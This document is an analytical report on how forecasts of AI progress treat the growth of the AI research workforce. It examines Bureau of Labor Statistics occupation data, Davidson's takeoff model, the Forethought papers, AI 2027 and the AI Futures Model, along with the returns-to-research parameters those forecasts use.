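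The Bureau warns that changes in methods and classifications make it difficult to evaluate projections for single occupations. Computer programmers are an extreme example. The Bureau counted 328,600 of them in 2014 and projected 302,200 for 2024, but its May 2025 survey found only 92,230 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The same survey found 1.69 million software developers, and some people once counted as programmers may be doing much the same work under that title. Figures for computer research scientists are easier to compare because the Bureau used the same definition in its May 2016 survey as in 2023, although the classification code changed. Even so, employers can change the titles they use.

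### Who the occupation leaves out

The occupation represents AI researchers poorly because it includes people who design programming languages, hardware and security systems, and leaves out anyone who does AI research under another title. A research engineer at a frontier AI company could well be counted as a software developer, and a professor as a university teacher. If only 2 percent of software developers did AI research, that would be about 34,000 people, nearly as many as in the whole occupation.

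CSET estimates that 519,000 people build AI systems in the United States. Even if all 38,600 computer research scientists were among them, more than 480,000 would hold other titles. Many of those people are not researchers, but the Bureau's projection for this occupation cannot stand in for a projection of the AI workforce.

Where computer research scientists work also suggests that the category misses much of the research at frontier companies. The federal government was their largest employer in 2024, with 29 percent of the jobs, while software publishers had 6 percent. The San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas together had 3,750 of these scientists in May 2023, about 11 percent of the national total. The metropolitan area with the highest concentration was Lexington Park, Maryland, home to a naval air station, where they held 7 of every thousand jobs, compared with fewer than 2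 in San Jose.

Pay data also suggest that the figures do not mainly describe the people frontier companies were competing for. The median salary in the occupation fell during a hiring boom, from $145,080 in May 2023 to $140,300 in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. A change in the mix of employers could have lowered the median, since software publishers paid almost twice as much as the federal government in 2024.

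The survey's estimates also lag behind a hiring boom. Each estimate pools responses from three years, so the May 2025 figure includes responses from November 2022. Recorded employment rose about 7 percent a year between May 2021 and May 2023, then 3 percent a year up to May 2025. Part of the earlier rise may reflect hiring before 2021.

For these reasons, the Bureau's growth rates are a poor input for models of AI progress. In the earlier example, software efficiency doubles every year. If a modeller measured research labour by this occupation, which had recorded growth of 4.6 percent a year, they would estimate the returns to research effort, r, at about 15, almost four times the value from counting arXiv authors.

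Data scientists are another possible proxy, and the Bureau expects their number to grow faster, by 34.6 percent between 2025 and 2035. But the occupation already had 275,600 workers in 2025, many of whom analyse business data rather than develop AI methods. Using data scientists as the proxy would raise projected growth from 2 percent to 3 percent a year, still far below the 19 percent a year recorded for arXiv's computer-science authors.

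### Why the Bureau projects no talent gap

When consultancies and recruiters forecast a talent gap, they are estimating how many jobs employers will be unable to fill. The Bureau, by contrast, does not project an overall shortage or surplus of workers. In its model, a larger labour force leads to more employment, and the two roughly balance in the final year.

A gap forecast subtracts the projected supply of workers from projected demand, so a small error in either projection can greatly change the result. Suppose an AI job market starts in balance at 100,000 people, with demand growing 20 percent a year and supply 15 percent. The gap after five years is about 48,000. If supply instead grows 17 percent a year, the gap is about 30,000. Rising pay could narrow it further by drawing people from other occupations and discouraging employers from hiring, so forecasts that leave out pay will tend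 to overestimate the gap.

The Bureau's figures for job openings count replacements for departing workers as well as new jobs, so they do not measure a shortage. It expects about 3,200 openings a year for computer research scientists between 2024 and 2034, or 32,000 over the decade, while employment rises by 7,900. About three-quarters of the openings therefore replace people who retire, leave the labour force or change occupation. The 2014–24 edition listed 6,000 openings for the whole decade, but it counted replacements on a narrower, net basis, so the difference does not show a fivefold rise in demand.

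Consultancy forecasts for the United States may not provide an independent check on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. In its evaluation for 2014–24, the Bureau said that all comparable occupational projections derive in some way from its own. A consultancy that builds on the Bureau's projections inherits the assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace, unless the consultancy replaces that assumption with its own.

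Even an accurate forecast of a shortage of AI workers would not show a shortage of researchers. Only one percent of the people in Element AI's 2020 count worked in research, so employers could fill every research post and still be short of many thousands of engineers and consultants.

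## Researcher growth becomes a parameter in takeoff models, 2020 to 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment and assumes that technology will advance at its usual pace. Some early forecasts of AI progress did roughly the reverse, projecting the technology and leaving out the people who develop it. A prominent example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power training an economically transformative AI system would take, then projected when someone could afford that much.

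### Progress without researchers

Cotra projected growth in three quantities: spending on the largest training run, the computing power a dollar buys, and software efficiency. Tom Davidson, who later built on her work, lists her best guesses in his *Takeoff speeds report*. She assumed software efficiency would double every two to three years until it reached a maximum. She set the rate within that range according to how long an AI system would have to work on each training example, and the number of researchers was not a factor.

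She started from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test on which software efficiency had doubled every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for her forecast because researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative system.

A fixed trend still has implications for hiring. Under the idea-production equation, software efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if research inputs keep growing too. Doubling every two and a half years is a log growth rate of about 28 percent a year. With returns to research effort of 1.25, the value Davidson later chose, research inputs would have to grow at a log rate of 22 percent a year. If people were the only input, the workforce would have to multiply by nearly 90 in 20 years. Cotra made no such forecast, but anyone who accepts both her trend and Davidson's equation has to expect either that much hiring or something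 else that makes up for the shortfall.

Growth in compute might make up for slower hiring, according to an argument in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. In several fields, including chess engines, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Theoretical insights alone would not explain why the two contributed similar amounts, but hardware could if some algorithms work only at large scale or if finding good ones takes many experiments. Epoch AI treats this conclusion as speculative. If it is right, Cotra's trend depends much more on fast growth in compute than on hiring.

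Either way, a hiring boom or a hiring freeze would leave the Bio Anchors date unchanged, because the calculation has nowhere to enter it.

### How Davidson turns research into progress

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replaced Cotra's fixed trend with a model of research. Epoch AI programmed the model, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can change the settings. It introduced the website in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

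Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that training the more capable AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency), so faster software progress would close the gap sooner.

To calculate software progress, the model first combines one year's research inputs. A simplified version in the *Takeoff speeds report* reads:

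I = L^(1−f) · C^f

L is the number of people doing AI software research, C is the effective compute used by AI systems that do such research, and f is the share of research tasks those systems have taken over. While people do all the research, f is 0 and the research input, I, equals L, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the input. When AI does all of it, f is 1 and the number of researchers no longer affects the input.

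The full model adds capital, which in hardware research means the machines and equipment researchers use to test chips and materials. For software, Davidson replaces capital with experiment compute and assigns it a fixed share of the tasks. This input includes only physical computing power, so better algorithms do not increase it. The production functions in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also treat inputs as imperfect substitutes, so a shortage of either people or chips can hold back progress.

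The model then adds the year's input to all the research done before. Each doubling of that total produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. This is the idea-production equation in another form, with returns, r, of 1.25. Davidson's model can also include a penalty for researchers duplicating one another's work, but he found that this makes little difference to his conclusions about self-accelerating software progress. Anyone who adds the penalty has to assume higher returns elsewhere to match the same past progress.

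### What he assumed about growth

Davidson's model takes labour growth as an input, except that the model computes when growth speeds up. He expects companies and governments to "wake up" to AI's economic potential once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he has research inputs grow faster from then on. The growth rates before and after that point are his own estimates.

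| Input | Before "wake up" | After "wake up" | Basis for the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in AI software research | 20% | 25% | The hardware rate, raised because AI software research was smaller and already growing faster |
| People and capital in hardware research | about 4% | 17% | Past research booms and the research budgets of chip companies |
| Number of chips worldwide | – | 22% | Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions output, time to build a chip factory |

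These are all log rates, so the number of people in software research grows by 22 percent a year before "wake up", doubling every 3.5 years, and by 28 percent a year after it, doubling every 2.8 years. Physical computing power, which researchers need for their experiments, grows considerably faster. After "wake up" the number of chips grows at a log rate of 22 percent a year, and the computing power a dollar buys at first doubles about every three years, a log rate of 23 percent. Together these add up to about 45 percent a year.

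Little of the evidence for the 25 percent figure concerns AI researchers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson started from the 17 percent he had chosen for hardware research. He based that on cases such as American defence research, whose funding grew at 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget, which grew at 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. Space research grew at 36 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, though from a small base. He also judged that finance, physics and materials science employed enough skilled people for the chip research workforce to double every three or four years.

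He chose a higher rate for software partly because the field was smaller, with perhaps $10 billion to $20 billion of annual spending compared with $70 billion for semiconductor research. The software field also already seemed to be growing faster than 17 percent. He would be surprised if the true rate after "wake up" were below 15 or above 40 percent.

Davidson caps hardware research more explicitly than software research. In the full report, hardware spending can grow until it reaches 3 percent of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year, which allows roughly 20 years of growth at 17 percent. His shorter account sets the cap at 1 percent. He gives no cap where he derives the software growth rate, although one could matter over a long period. To illustrate how much harder research might become before AI can do all of it, he assumes cumulative research grows at 23 percent for 20 years, a hundredfold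 increase. If the workforce grew by as much from the 20,000 good researchers he assumed at the time, it would reach two million.

Another weakness is that Davidson applied his estimate of spending growth to the number of researchers, which grows more slowly than spending when pay rises. He calculates that if salaries rise 2 percent a year faster than prices, 25 percent growth in spending means only 23 percent growth in researchers. Yet his listed model settings use 20 and 25 percent for growth in the number of researchers. The gap is only two percentage points, but it would widen if companies bid up pay to hire the same researchers.

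The estimate of the workforce's starting size is rougher still. Davidson's model uses 1.6 million people in 2022, which he got by multiplying the world's population by the share of world output spent on AI software research, 0.02 percent. He concedes that the true figure is 10 to 100 times lower, since these workers earn far more than average and their employers spend unusually heavily on equipment. He got the separate figure of 20,000 by taking DeepMind's total headcount of 1,000 and guessing that worldwide research was 20 times as large. These errors have little effect on his forecast of human-driven progress, where only the workforce's growth rate matters.

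### Paper authors as a proxy for researchers

The 20 percent rate for software research comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted distinct paper authors in three areas of machine learning as a proxy for the number of researchers. Besiroglu weighted the number of authors in each country by the average salary of scientists there, and Davidson then adjusted the results for inflation. Between 2012 and 2020, research inputs grew 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in machine learning on graphs (networks of linked data).

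Davidson suspected that all three figures were too high. The number of authors does not reliably track the number of full-time researchers, and the salary adjustment does not account for newcomers within a country being mostly young. His model also depends on the running total of research, which would have grown more slowly than annual inputs if the field had expanded less quickly before 2012.

Davidson used the lowest figure, mainly for consistency. OpenAI had measured a 16-month doubling in software efficiency on ImageNet, which implies growth of 52 percent. Dividing this by the 20 percent growth in computer vision research gives returns of about 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra's view that progress towards AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, would be slower than on ImageNet.

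Because Davidson projected the same series he had used to estimate r, the choice of author count makes almost no difference while past growth continues. With the 36 percent growth rate for language processing, his halved returns would have been 0.72 and software progress 26 percent, against 25 percent with the computer vision figures. The forecast depends on how much future growth differs from past growth, and in Davidson's model growth rises by only a quarter, from 20 to 25 percent.

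The choice matters much more once AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Even without new chips, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Davidson's r is above 1 using the computer vision count, but would have been below 1 using the language-processing count. Computer vision was the better match because his progress data came from image recognition. But the proxy is too uncertain to establish whether r is above 1, and he sensibly let r range from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations.

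### Halving the growth of research labour

Suppose the research workforce has grown at 20 percent a year for many years and AI does none of the work. Leaving experiment compute aside, software efficiency grows at 1.25 × 20, or 25 percent a year, and doubles every 2.8 years. If workforce growth halves to 10 percent, software growth eventually halves too, to 12.5 percent, and a doubling takes 5.5 years.

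This takes time, because the running total includes all the research done while the workforce was growing faster. At the start, the total equals 1/0.20, or five years of research at the current annual rate. After t years it is:

- 5e^(0.2t) if the workforce keeps growing at 20 percent
- 10e^(0.1t) − 5 if growth halves

After ten years, the total has multiplied by 7.4 with fast hiring and by 4.4 with slow hiring. Raising these to the power 1.25 gives the improvement in software efficiency, which is 12.2-fold with fast hiring and 6.4-fold with slow hiring. With slow hiring, the 12.2-fold improvement takes a little over 14 years, about four years longer. If experiment compute kept growing quickly, it would probably offset part of this delay.

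The effect on takeoff is smaller, because spending and better chips also increase effective compute. Davidson estimates that, without help from AI, the effective compute in the largest training run would grow about 3.2-fold a year, enough to cross the 10,000-fold gap in eight years. Halving labour growth after "wake up", from 25 to 12.5 percent, would eventually lower that to about 2.7-fold. Crossing the gap at that pace would take a little over nine years.

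Hiring matters less as AI takes over research tasks. In the simplified equation, research inputs grow at this rate:

g_I = (1 − f) · g_L + f · g_C

Davidson uses a round figure of 100 percent for growth in effective compute. At that rate, AI adds 25 percentage points of growth once it does a quarter of the tasks, which equals the growth he had assumed for the entire human workforce. He thinks AI would more realistically match the human contribution at around 35 percent of tasks, partly because the tasks AI cannot yet do would slow the rest.

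### How the model aged

Davidson reported a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors with the same assumptions about how much compute AGI requires. He attributed the difference to higher spending on training runs, help from AI in research, and the chance that developers could use spare computing power to automate work sooner, but not to faster hiring. The simulations in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gave a median of 2045.

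The AI Futures Model, a later timelines model, reports that Davidson's model put AGI in 2040 with his chosen settings. It adds that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that updating the inputs to reflect this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It does not mention researcher growth as an input that proved too low. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Davidson's projected labour growth with later hiring.

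An earlier re-run of the model moved the date just as far without changing the hiring assumptions. When Davidson released his draft, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the assumed compute needed for AGI with 2020 algorithms from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 operations. He also suggested doubling r to 2.5 and shrinking the gap between partial and full automation from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. With these changes, the model put runaway progress in 2028.

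Faster algorithmic progress is weak evidence that the workforce grew faster than Davidson assumed, because higher returns to research would have had the same effect. Davidson wrote in 2023 that software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year, far faster than in his model. With returns (r) of 1.25, research inputs would have to grow by 74 percent a year to sustain that pace. With r at 2.5, his value before he halved it, they would have to grow by only 32 percent, close to the 28 percent he assumed after "wake up". Halving r could therefore account for most of the model's shortfall, though growth in experiment compute may also have contributed.

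The number of arXiv authors grew after 2021 by about 19 percent a year in computer science and perhaps 30 percent in AI. This suggests that it was reasonable for Davidson to assume growth of 22 percent before "wake up" and 28 percent after. But he had also used author counts as his starting proxy, so they cannot show that he measured research labour correctly. Payrolls at frontier companies would test only part of what he was modelling, which was AI software research worldwide.

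## Models of 2025 calibrated on past researcher growth

Davidson's 2023 model used past researcher growth to estimate the returns to research effort and future researcher growth to project progress. Most forecasters in 2025 concentrated on one or the other. Forethought, a research organisation, needed only past growth for its two papers on what would happen once AI did all AI research, because human hiring would hardly matter by then. Other forecasters asked how long companies could keep hiring at their recent pace, or projected spending or computing power instead of researcher numbers.

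### Returns to research, field by field

In the first Forethought paper, from March 2025, Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems did all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. The outcome again depends on r, which they define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

To double software once, researchers have to double cumulative research 1/r times. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers to do it. Leaving aside duplicated work, the time needed for each doubling changes by a factor of:

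2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last and progress fizzles out. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

Nobody can observe this process yet, so Eth and Davidson studied human research instead, using the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. Their method is roughly to divide the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software efficiency.

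| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months (Epoch AI) or 16 months (OpenAI) | 1.4 |
| Language models | 8 months (Epoch AI) | 1.4 or more (preliminary) |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months (OpenAI) | – |
| The board game Go | 4 months (OpenAI) | – |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | – | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | – | 1.1 |
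| Solvers for logic problems | – | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 2.8 years | about 4 |

Epoch AI produced all the estimates of r except the last. For image recognition, its analysts used OpenAlex, a publication database, to count researchers whose papers involved both computer vision and deep learning. Their estimate of r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson say the true uncertainty is wider, because the average researcher may have become more or less able over the period and another way of counting might be more appropriate.

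For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson estimated workforce growth themselves. Between 1970 and 2014, computer programming jobs in the United States rose about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science 25-fold and master's degrees 20-fold. They put the growth of all three at around 7 percent a year. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year, four times as fast, so r is about 4. The jobs figure alone gives 5.8 percent a year, which would make r nearly 5. They trust their estimate for algorithms least, with good reason, since most programmers do not invent algorithms.

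The image-recognition estimate rests on far faster growth. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and r is 1.4, research effort must double about every 12.6 months, or grow by 94 percent a year. This inference is rough because Epoch AI used a fuller statistical model than simple division. In 2023, Davidson had used a much lower growth rate for computer vision, 20 percent a year, based on Besiroglu's salary-weighted author counts. At that rate, research effort would take nearly four years to double, and r would be about 5.

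Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was counted. Few people worked on deep learning for images in 2012, so a count limited to them starts low and climbs steeply. Computer vision as a whole was already an established field.

### How a wrong growth rate biases r

Overestimating past researcher growth makes r too low, because it attributes the same progress to a larger increase in research. Suppose the number of authors doubles every 12.6 months, as above, but a third of that growth comes from larger teams and from established scientists who add deep learning to their papers without doing more research. True research effort would then double every 18.9 months. Dividing by 9 months gives an r of 2.1 instead of 1.4. After full automation, each doubling of software would then take 70 percent as long as the last, instead of 82 percent.

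With growth measured in log rates, the general rule is:

estimated r = true r × (true growth / measured growth)

A fairly small error can reverse the forecast when the value is near 1. If the true value is 1.2 and the author count exaggerates growth by 30 percent, the estimate comes out at 0.92. The forecaster would then expect progress to slow after automation when it would speed up.

The direction of the error is unclear. Author counts probably exaggerate growth in research effort, because teams have become larger and newcomers contribute less. But if companies that publish little grew faster than the rest of the field, the counts understate that growth, which raises the estimate of r. Ignoring the growth of computing power also raises it.

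Eth and Davidson's own adjustments are at least as large as these errors. They think r might double once they include improvements made after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning, and might double again because software research also produces new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because their scenario holds computing power constant, whereas human researchers had more of it every year. With some reluctance, they put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

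### The second Forethought paper

Five months later, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) started from the same 1.4 and set out each adjustment separately.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Doubled | More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
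| Raised by 45 percent | Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The evidence for these steps varies a lot. For the first, small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden used 2. They based the cut by a quarter on their own judgement. The factor of 9/16 replaces Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time with OpenAI's 16 months. They made this change because OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed standard of performance, which partly removes the benefit of larger computers.

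For the last step, they estimate that software could become about ten billion times more efficient, or go through ten successive tenfold gains, before it reaches a limit. They assume that each tenfold gain lowers r by 0.17, a tenth of its starting value, and that three of these gains will have happened by 2030.

All of these adjustments are proportional, so an error in the original count of researchers carries through to the final value in the same proportion. If research effort grew 20 percent faster than the number of authors, the starting value of r would be 1.17 and the final value 1.0, the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress. If it grew a third more slowly, the final value would be 1.8. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

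The model also accounts for duplicated work, which the simple formula above leaves out. It gives labour an exponent of 0.5, because experiments need computing power as well as people, and multiplies this by 0.6 to adjust for duplication among researchers working in parallel. With the resulting exponent of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers would raise the immediate pace of progress by only 23 percent, and a company would need ten times as many people to double it. Even a very large error in a headcount forecast would change the next year's progress only modestly, although the effect would grow as the extra research accumulated.

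AI systems have an advantage here because they can be both more numerous and faster than human researchers. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Under their exponents, the greater number multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the greater speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed has the larger effect because one fast thinker does not duplicate anyone's work. Together these make progress 15 times as fast. After comparing this result with interviews and other estimates, they chose a more cautious median estimate of 8 times.

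The low labour exponent also makes r less decisive than it was in the first paper. The time for each doubling now changes by a factor of:

2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1))

At their median r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 11 percent in the simple formula. Most of the rapid progress in the first few months comes from the initial jump in research labour. Their simulations give a roughly 60 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and a 20 percent chance of ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact figures.

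### How long human hiring can keep doubling

Neither Forethought paper needs to forecast human hiring after automation, but when automation arrives may well depend on hiring before then. Steady progress requires an ever larger research workforce, and companies will eventually run out of suitable people. This shortage, along with the limits that money, electricity and chip production place on growth in computing power, is the basis of an argument that AI will either reach AGI by around 2030 or slow down markedly.

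The evidence for rapid growth is mostly company headcount. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, doubling every 14 months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled. The yearly number of machine-learning papers had been doubling about every two years. The argument's premise is that the workforce must double every one to three years to sustain progress. Its forecast is that this will be possible until the end of the decade and become difficult in the early 2030s.

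It does not specify how many recruits are available, but the date can be reconstructed with a simple formula:

years left = doubling time × log₂(available people / current researchers)

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier companies employed 5,000 researchers in 2025. The table shows how many years they could keep doubling that number before hiring everyone in pools of different sizes. The middle pool roughly equals the number of computer-science authors on arXiv in 2025, and the largest matches the number of software developers in the United States.

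| Available people | Doubling every year | Every 14 months | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 300,000 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| 1.7 million | 8.4 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 25.2 |

At OpenAI's rate, the two smaller pools run out in about 2029 and 2032, close to the dates in the argument. At the rate of growth in papers, the middle pool would last until about 2037. With a doubling every three years, it would last until about 2043. A limit around 2030 therefore requires both very fast hiring and a fairly small pool. A doubling time of anywhere from one to three years is much too wide a range to support such a specific date.

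Disagreement about how many people could do the work has little effect on the estimate of when workforce growth reaches its limit. If the workforce doubles every year, a pool ten times as large allows only 3.3 more doublings, which postpones the limit by little more than three years. A stricter standard for frontier researchers would not bring the date forward by decades either.

Growth would slow well before companies had hired everyone. To double every year from 5,000 researchers, they would need to add 5,000 people in the first year, 10,000 in the second and 20,000 in the third, which equals Tencent's 2017 estimate of the number of AI graduates worldwide each year. Universities have presumably expanded since then, and companies also recruit from physics, mathematics and software engineering, but other employers in those fields would raise pay to keep their staff.

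The argument's main weakness is that it uses company headcount as evidence of researcher growth, even though OpenAI's 3,000 employees included sales, legal and operations staff. If research staff grew more slowly than the whole company, the pool would last longer, but past progress would also have needed less researcher growth than the headcount suggests.

AI assistance could postpone the limit. Tools that made every researcher twice as productive would have the same effect as doubling the workforce, which takes one to three years at the assumed hiring rates. To keep up the same progress without hiring, companies would need to double productivity again every one to three years.

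If both inputs did slow down, the delay would be large, though perhaps smaller than the argument's estimate. Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, 4-fold from more computing power and 3-fold from better algorithms. At that rate, it grows about 500-fold in 2.5 years, roughly the time from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The argument's estimate for the same advance is over 14 years if compute and algorithms improve by just 50 percent a year. That is about right if the two combined grow 50 percent a year. If each grows 50 percent, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year and the advance takes a little under eight years.

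### The slowdown after 2028 in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI could automate its own development within a few years, includes a slowdown of this kind. A separate model estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that matches the best human programmers but may still have worse judgement about what to research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 from different forecasters, and 2027 is among the most likely single years in all the model-based forecasts.

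The model continues recent trends through 2028. It then halves the yearly growth factors, from 4.7 to 2.35 for training compute and from 3 to 1.5 for algorithmic improvement. In log terms, this cuts growth in compute by 45 percent and algorithmic improvement by 63 percent, so the model slows research considerably more than it slows the supply of chips.

The rule adjusts progress directly and does not include a headcount, but its implications for hiring can be roughly estimated with the two-input version of the idea-production equation. Suppose growth in people and growth in experiment compute had contributed equally to better algorithms, and growth in experiment compute slows by the same 45 percent as growth in training compute. For algorithmic improvement to slow by 63 percent, growth in research labour would have to fall by about 81 percent. A workforce that had been doubling every year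 would then grow by only 14 percent a year.

Such a sharp fall is possible if companies run short of recruits or money, but the equation implies that progress would take years to slow after hiring slowed. The rule applies the whole reduction at once, so its forecasts for the first years after 2028 are rather pessimistic.

The model averages the rates for compute and algorithms to get the overall pace of progress. If AI gave no help with research, the pace after 2028 would be a little under half what it was before. AI assistance raises only the rate for algorithms.

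A critic called the post-2028 figures implausibly optimistic, arguing that spending on research and development could not continue on the path the model implied. Starting from about $4 billion at OpenAI in 2024 and multiplying by 2.6 a year gives $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide invested in enterprise software in 2024. He argued that investors want profits and would stop paying long before then. He therefore expected growth to collapse instead of halving, so if superhuman coders were not ready by about 2027, they might not arrive until the mid-2030s or later.

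One of the forecasters behind the model replied that the criticism seemed plausible and that the figures were his quick guesses. He thought changing them would have little effect on the most likely year or the median. He also did not expect such a steep drop, because AI systems close to AGI would bring in more revenue and keep investors interested. He agreed that the forecast should leave a substantial chance of much later dates, and his own 90th percentile was already beyond 2050.

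His defence works well for the most likely year, 2027, which comes before the slowdown starts. It is less convincing for the medians of 2030 and 2033, because a forecaster who expected growth to collapse after 2028 would have to move both later. The disagreement is also mainly about money. The critic's $183 billion covers computing power as well as salaries, and neither side estimated how many researchers companies would hire or where they would find them.

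In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer to AI 2027 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. By then they had a successor model that takes human headcount as an explicit input (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

### Projecting money or computing power instead

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses investment in research instead of projecting the number of researchers. According to AI Futures Project, GATE estimates the training compute needed for AGI in the same way as Bio Anchors and, like Davidson's model, adds the effect of AI automating research and development.

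An advantage of using investment is that spending can respond to economic growth inside the model, so an AI boom can fund more research. A preset headcount path does not allow this. Financial data are also easier to find than research staff figures.

Spending overstates growth in the number of researchers when pay rises. If a company doubles its research payroll and average pay goes up by half, its staff grows by only a third. In log terms, spending has grown by 0.69 and staff by 0.29. This matters little while pay keeps rising at its past rate, because estimates of the returns to research based on past spending already include the effect of rising pay. But if companies began to run out of recruits, pay would rise faster, and a model based on spending would continue to predict rapid progress while the number of researchers hardly changed.

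A note published in November 2025 on slowdowns in computing power goes further and leaves labour out of its main model altogether, restoring it only in an appendix. The effect of this choice follows from the two-input equation. Without labour, the steady-state growth of software efficiency is:

g_S = (ζ/β) · g_C

Halving compute growth then halves the growth of software efficiency. If the model includes labour, the result also depends on hiring. Suppose that compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year, that the research workforce has been doubling every two years, and that the two have equal exponents. Compute then accounts for 73 percent of steady-state progress and people for 27 percent. If compute growth halves and hiring continues as before, progress slows by 37 percent.

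If hiring also slows by half, progress halves, as in the model without labour. Leaving labour out therefore means assuming that workforce growth will speed up and slow down in step with growth in computing power. This may be reasonable when a shortage of money causes the slowdown, since the same budgets pay for chips and salaries. It is less reasonable when the cause is a shortage of electricity or chips, because companies could then use the money they saved to hire more researchers.

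The compute-only model also cannot represent a shortage of recruits. If the workforce stopped growing while compute kept growing, that model would show no slowdown, whereas in the example with labour, steady-state progress would fall by 27 percent.

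## Year-by-year headcount paths in the models of December 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027 with one that includes both people and computing power as inputs to research. The AI Futures Model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a project trying to build AGI, and how fast AI will improve afterwards. Its developers set the growth of human labour and computing power by hand, as input time series. Both series describe a single company, the one running the leading AI project, whereas Davidson had modelled AI software research worldwide.

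### How coders enter the AI Futures Model

The model divides coding into many tasks of varying difficulty. People can work on any of them, while AI systems can do only some. The share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The labour that goes into task i is:

G_i = L_i + η_i · C_i

L_i is the number of coders on the task and C_i is the computing power that runs AI coders on it. The multiplier η_i (eta) converts computing power into coding labour. It is zero until AI can do the task and keeps rising after that.

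The model divides coders and computing power among the tasks to get the most coding done. If the tasks are equally important and AI can do none of them, every task gets the same number of people. As AI takes over tasks, the coders move to the remaining ones.

Extra work on one task makes up only slightly for neglect of another. To reflect this, the model combines the tasks with an exponent of −2:

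L_C = (average of G_i^(−2))^(−1/2)

Suppose a company has 1,000 coders, and AI takes over half their tasks, supplying practically unlimited labour for those tasks. The coders concentrate on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. The formula then gives a total equal to about 2,800 coders working without AI, compared with 2,000 if the company had hired another 1,000 people instead of using AI.

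The model then raises total coding labour to the power of about 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders increase speed only tenfold.

The model then combines this adjusted labour with experiment compute, which has its own exponent of about 0.65, to calculate how fast the company runs experiments. Each input is slightly harder to replace with the other than if the model simply multiplied powers of the two. There is therefore a limit to how much even unlimited coding labour could speed up research. The developers are very unsure of this limit, and their 90 percent range for it runs from 2 to 201 times.

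If labour and compute have equal weight at the start, a company that doubles its coders completes experiments about 19 percent faster, while one that hires 10 percent more coders completes them about 2 percent faster. This report assumes equal weights for simplicity, but a company would need to hire implausibly many coders to speed up research much under any weighting in which compute matters.

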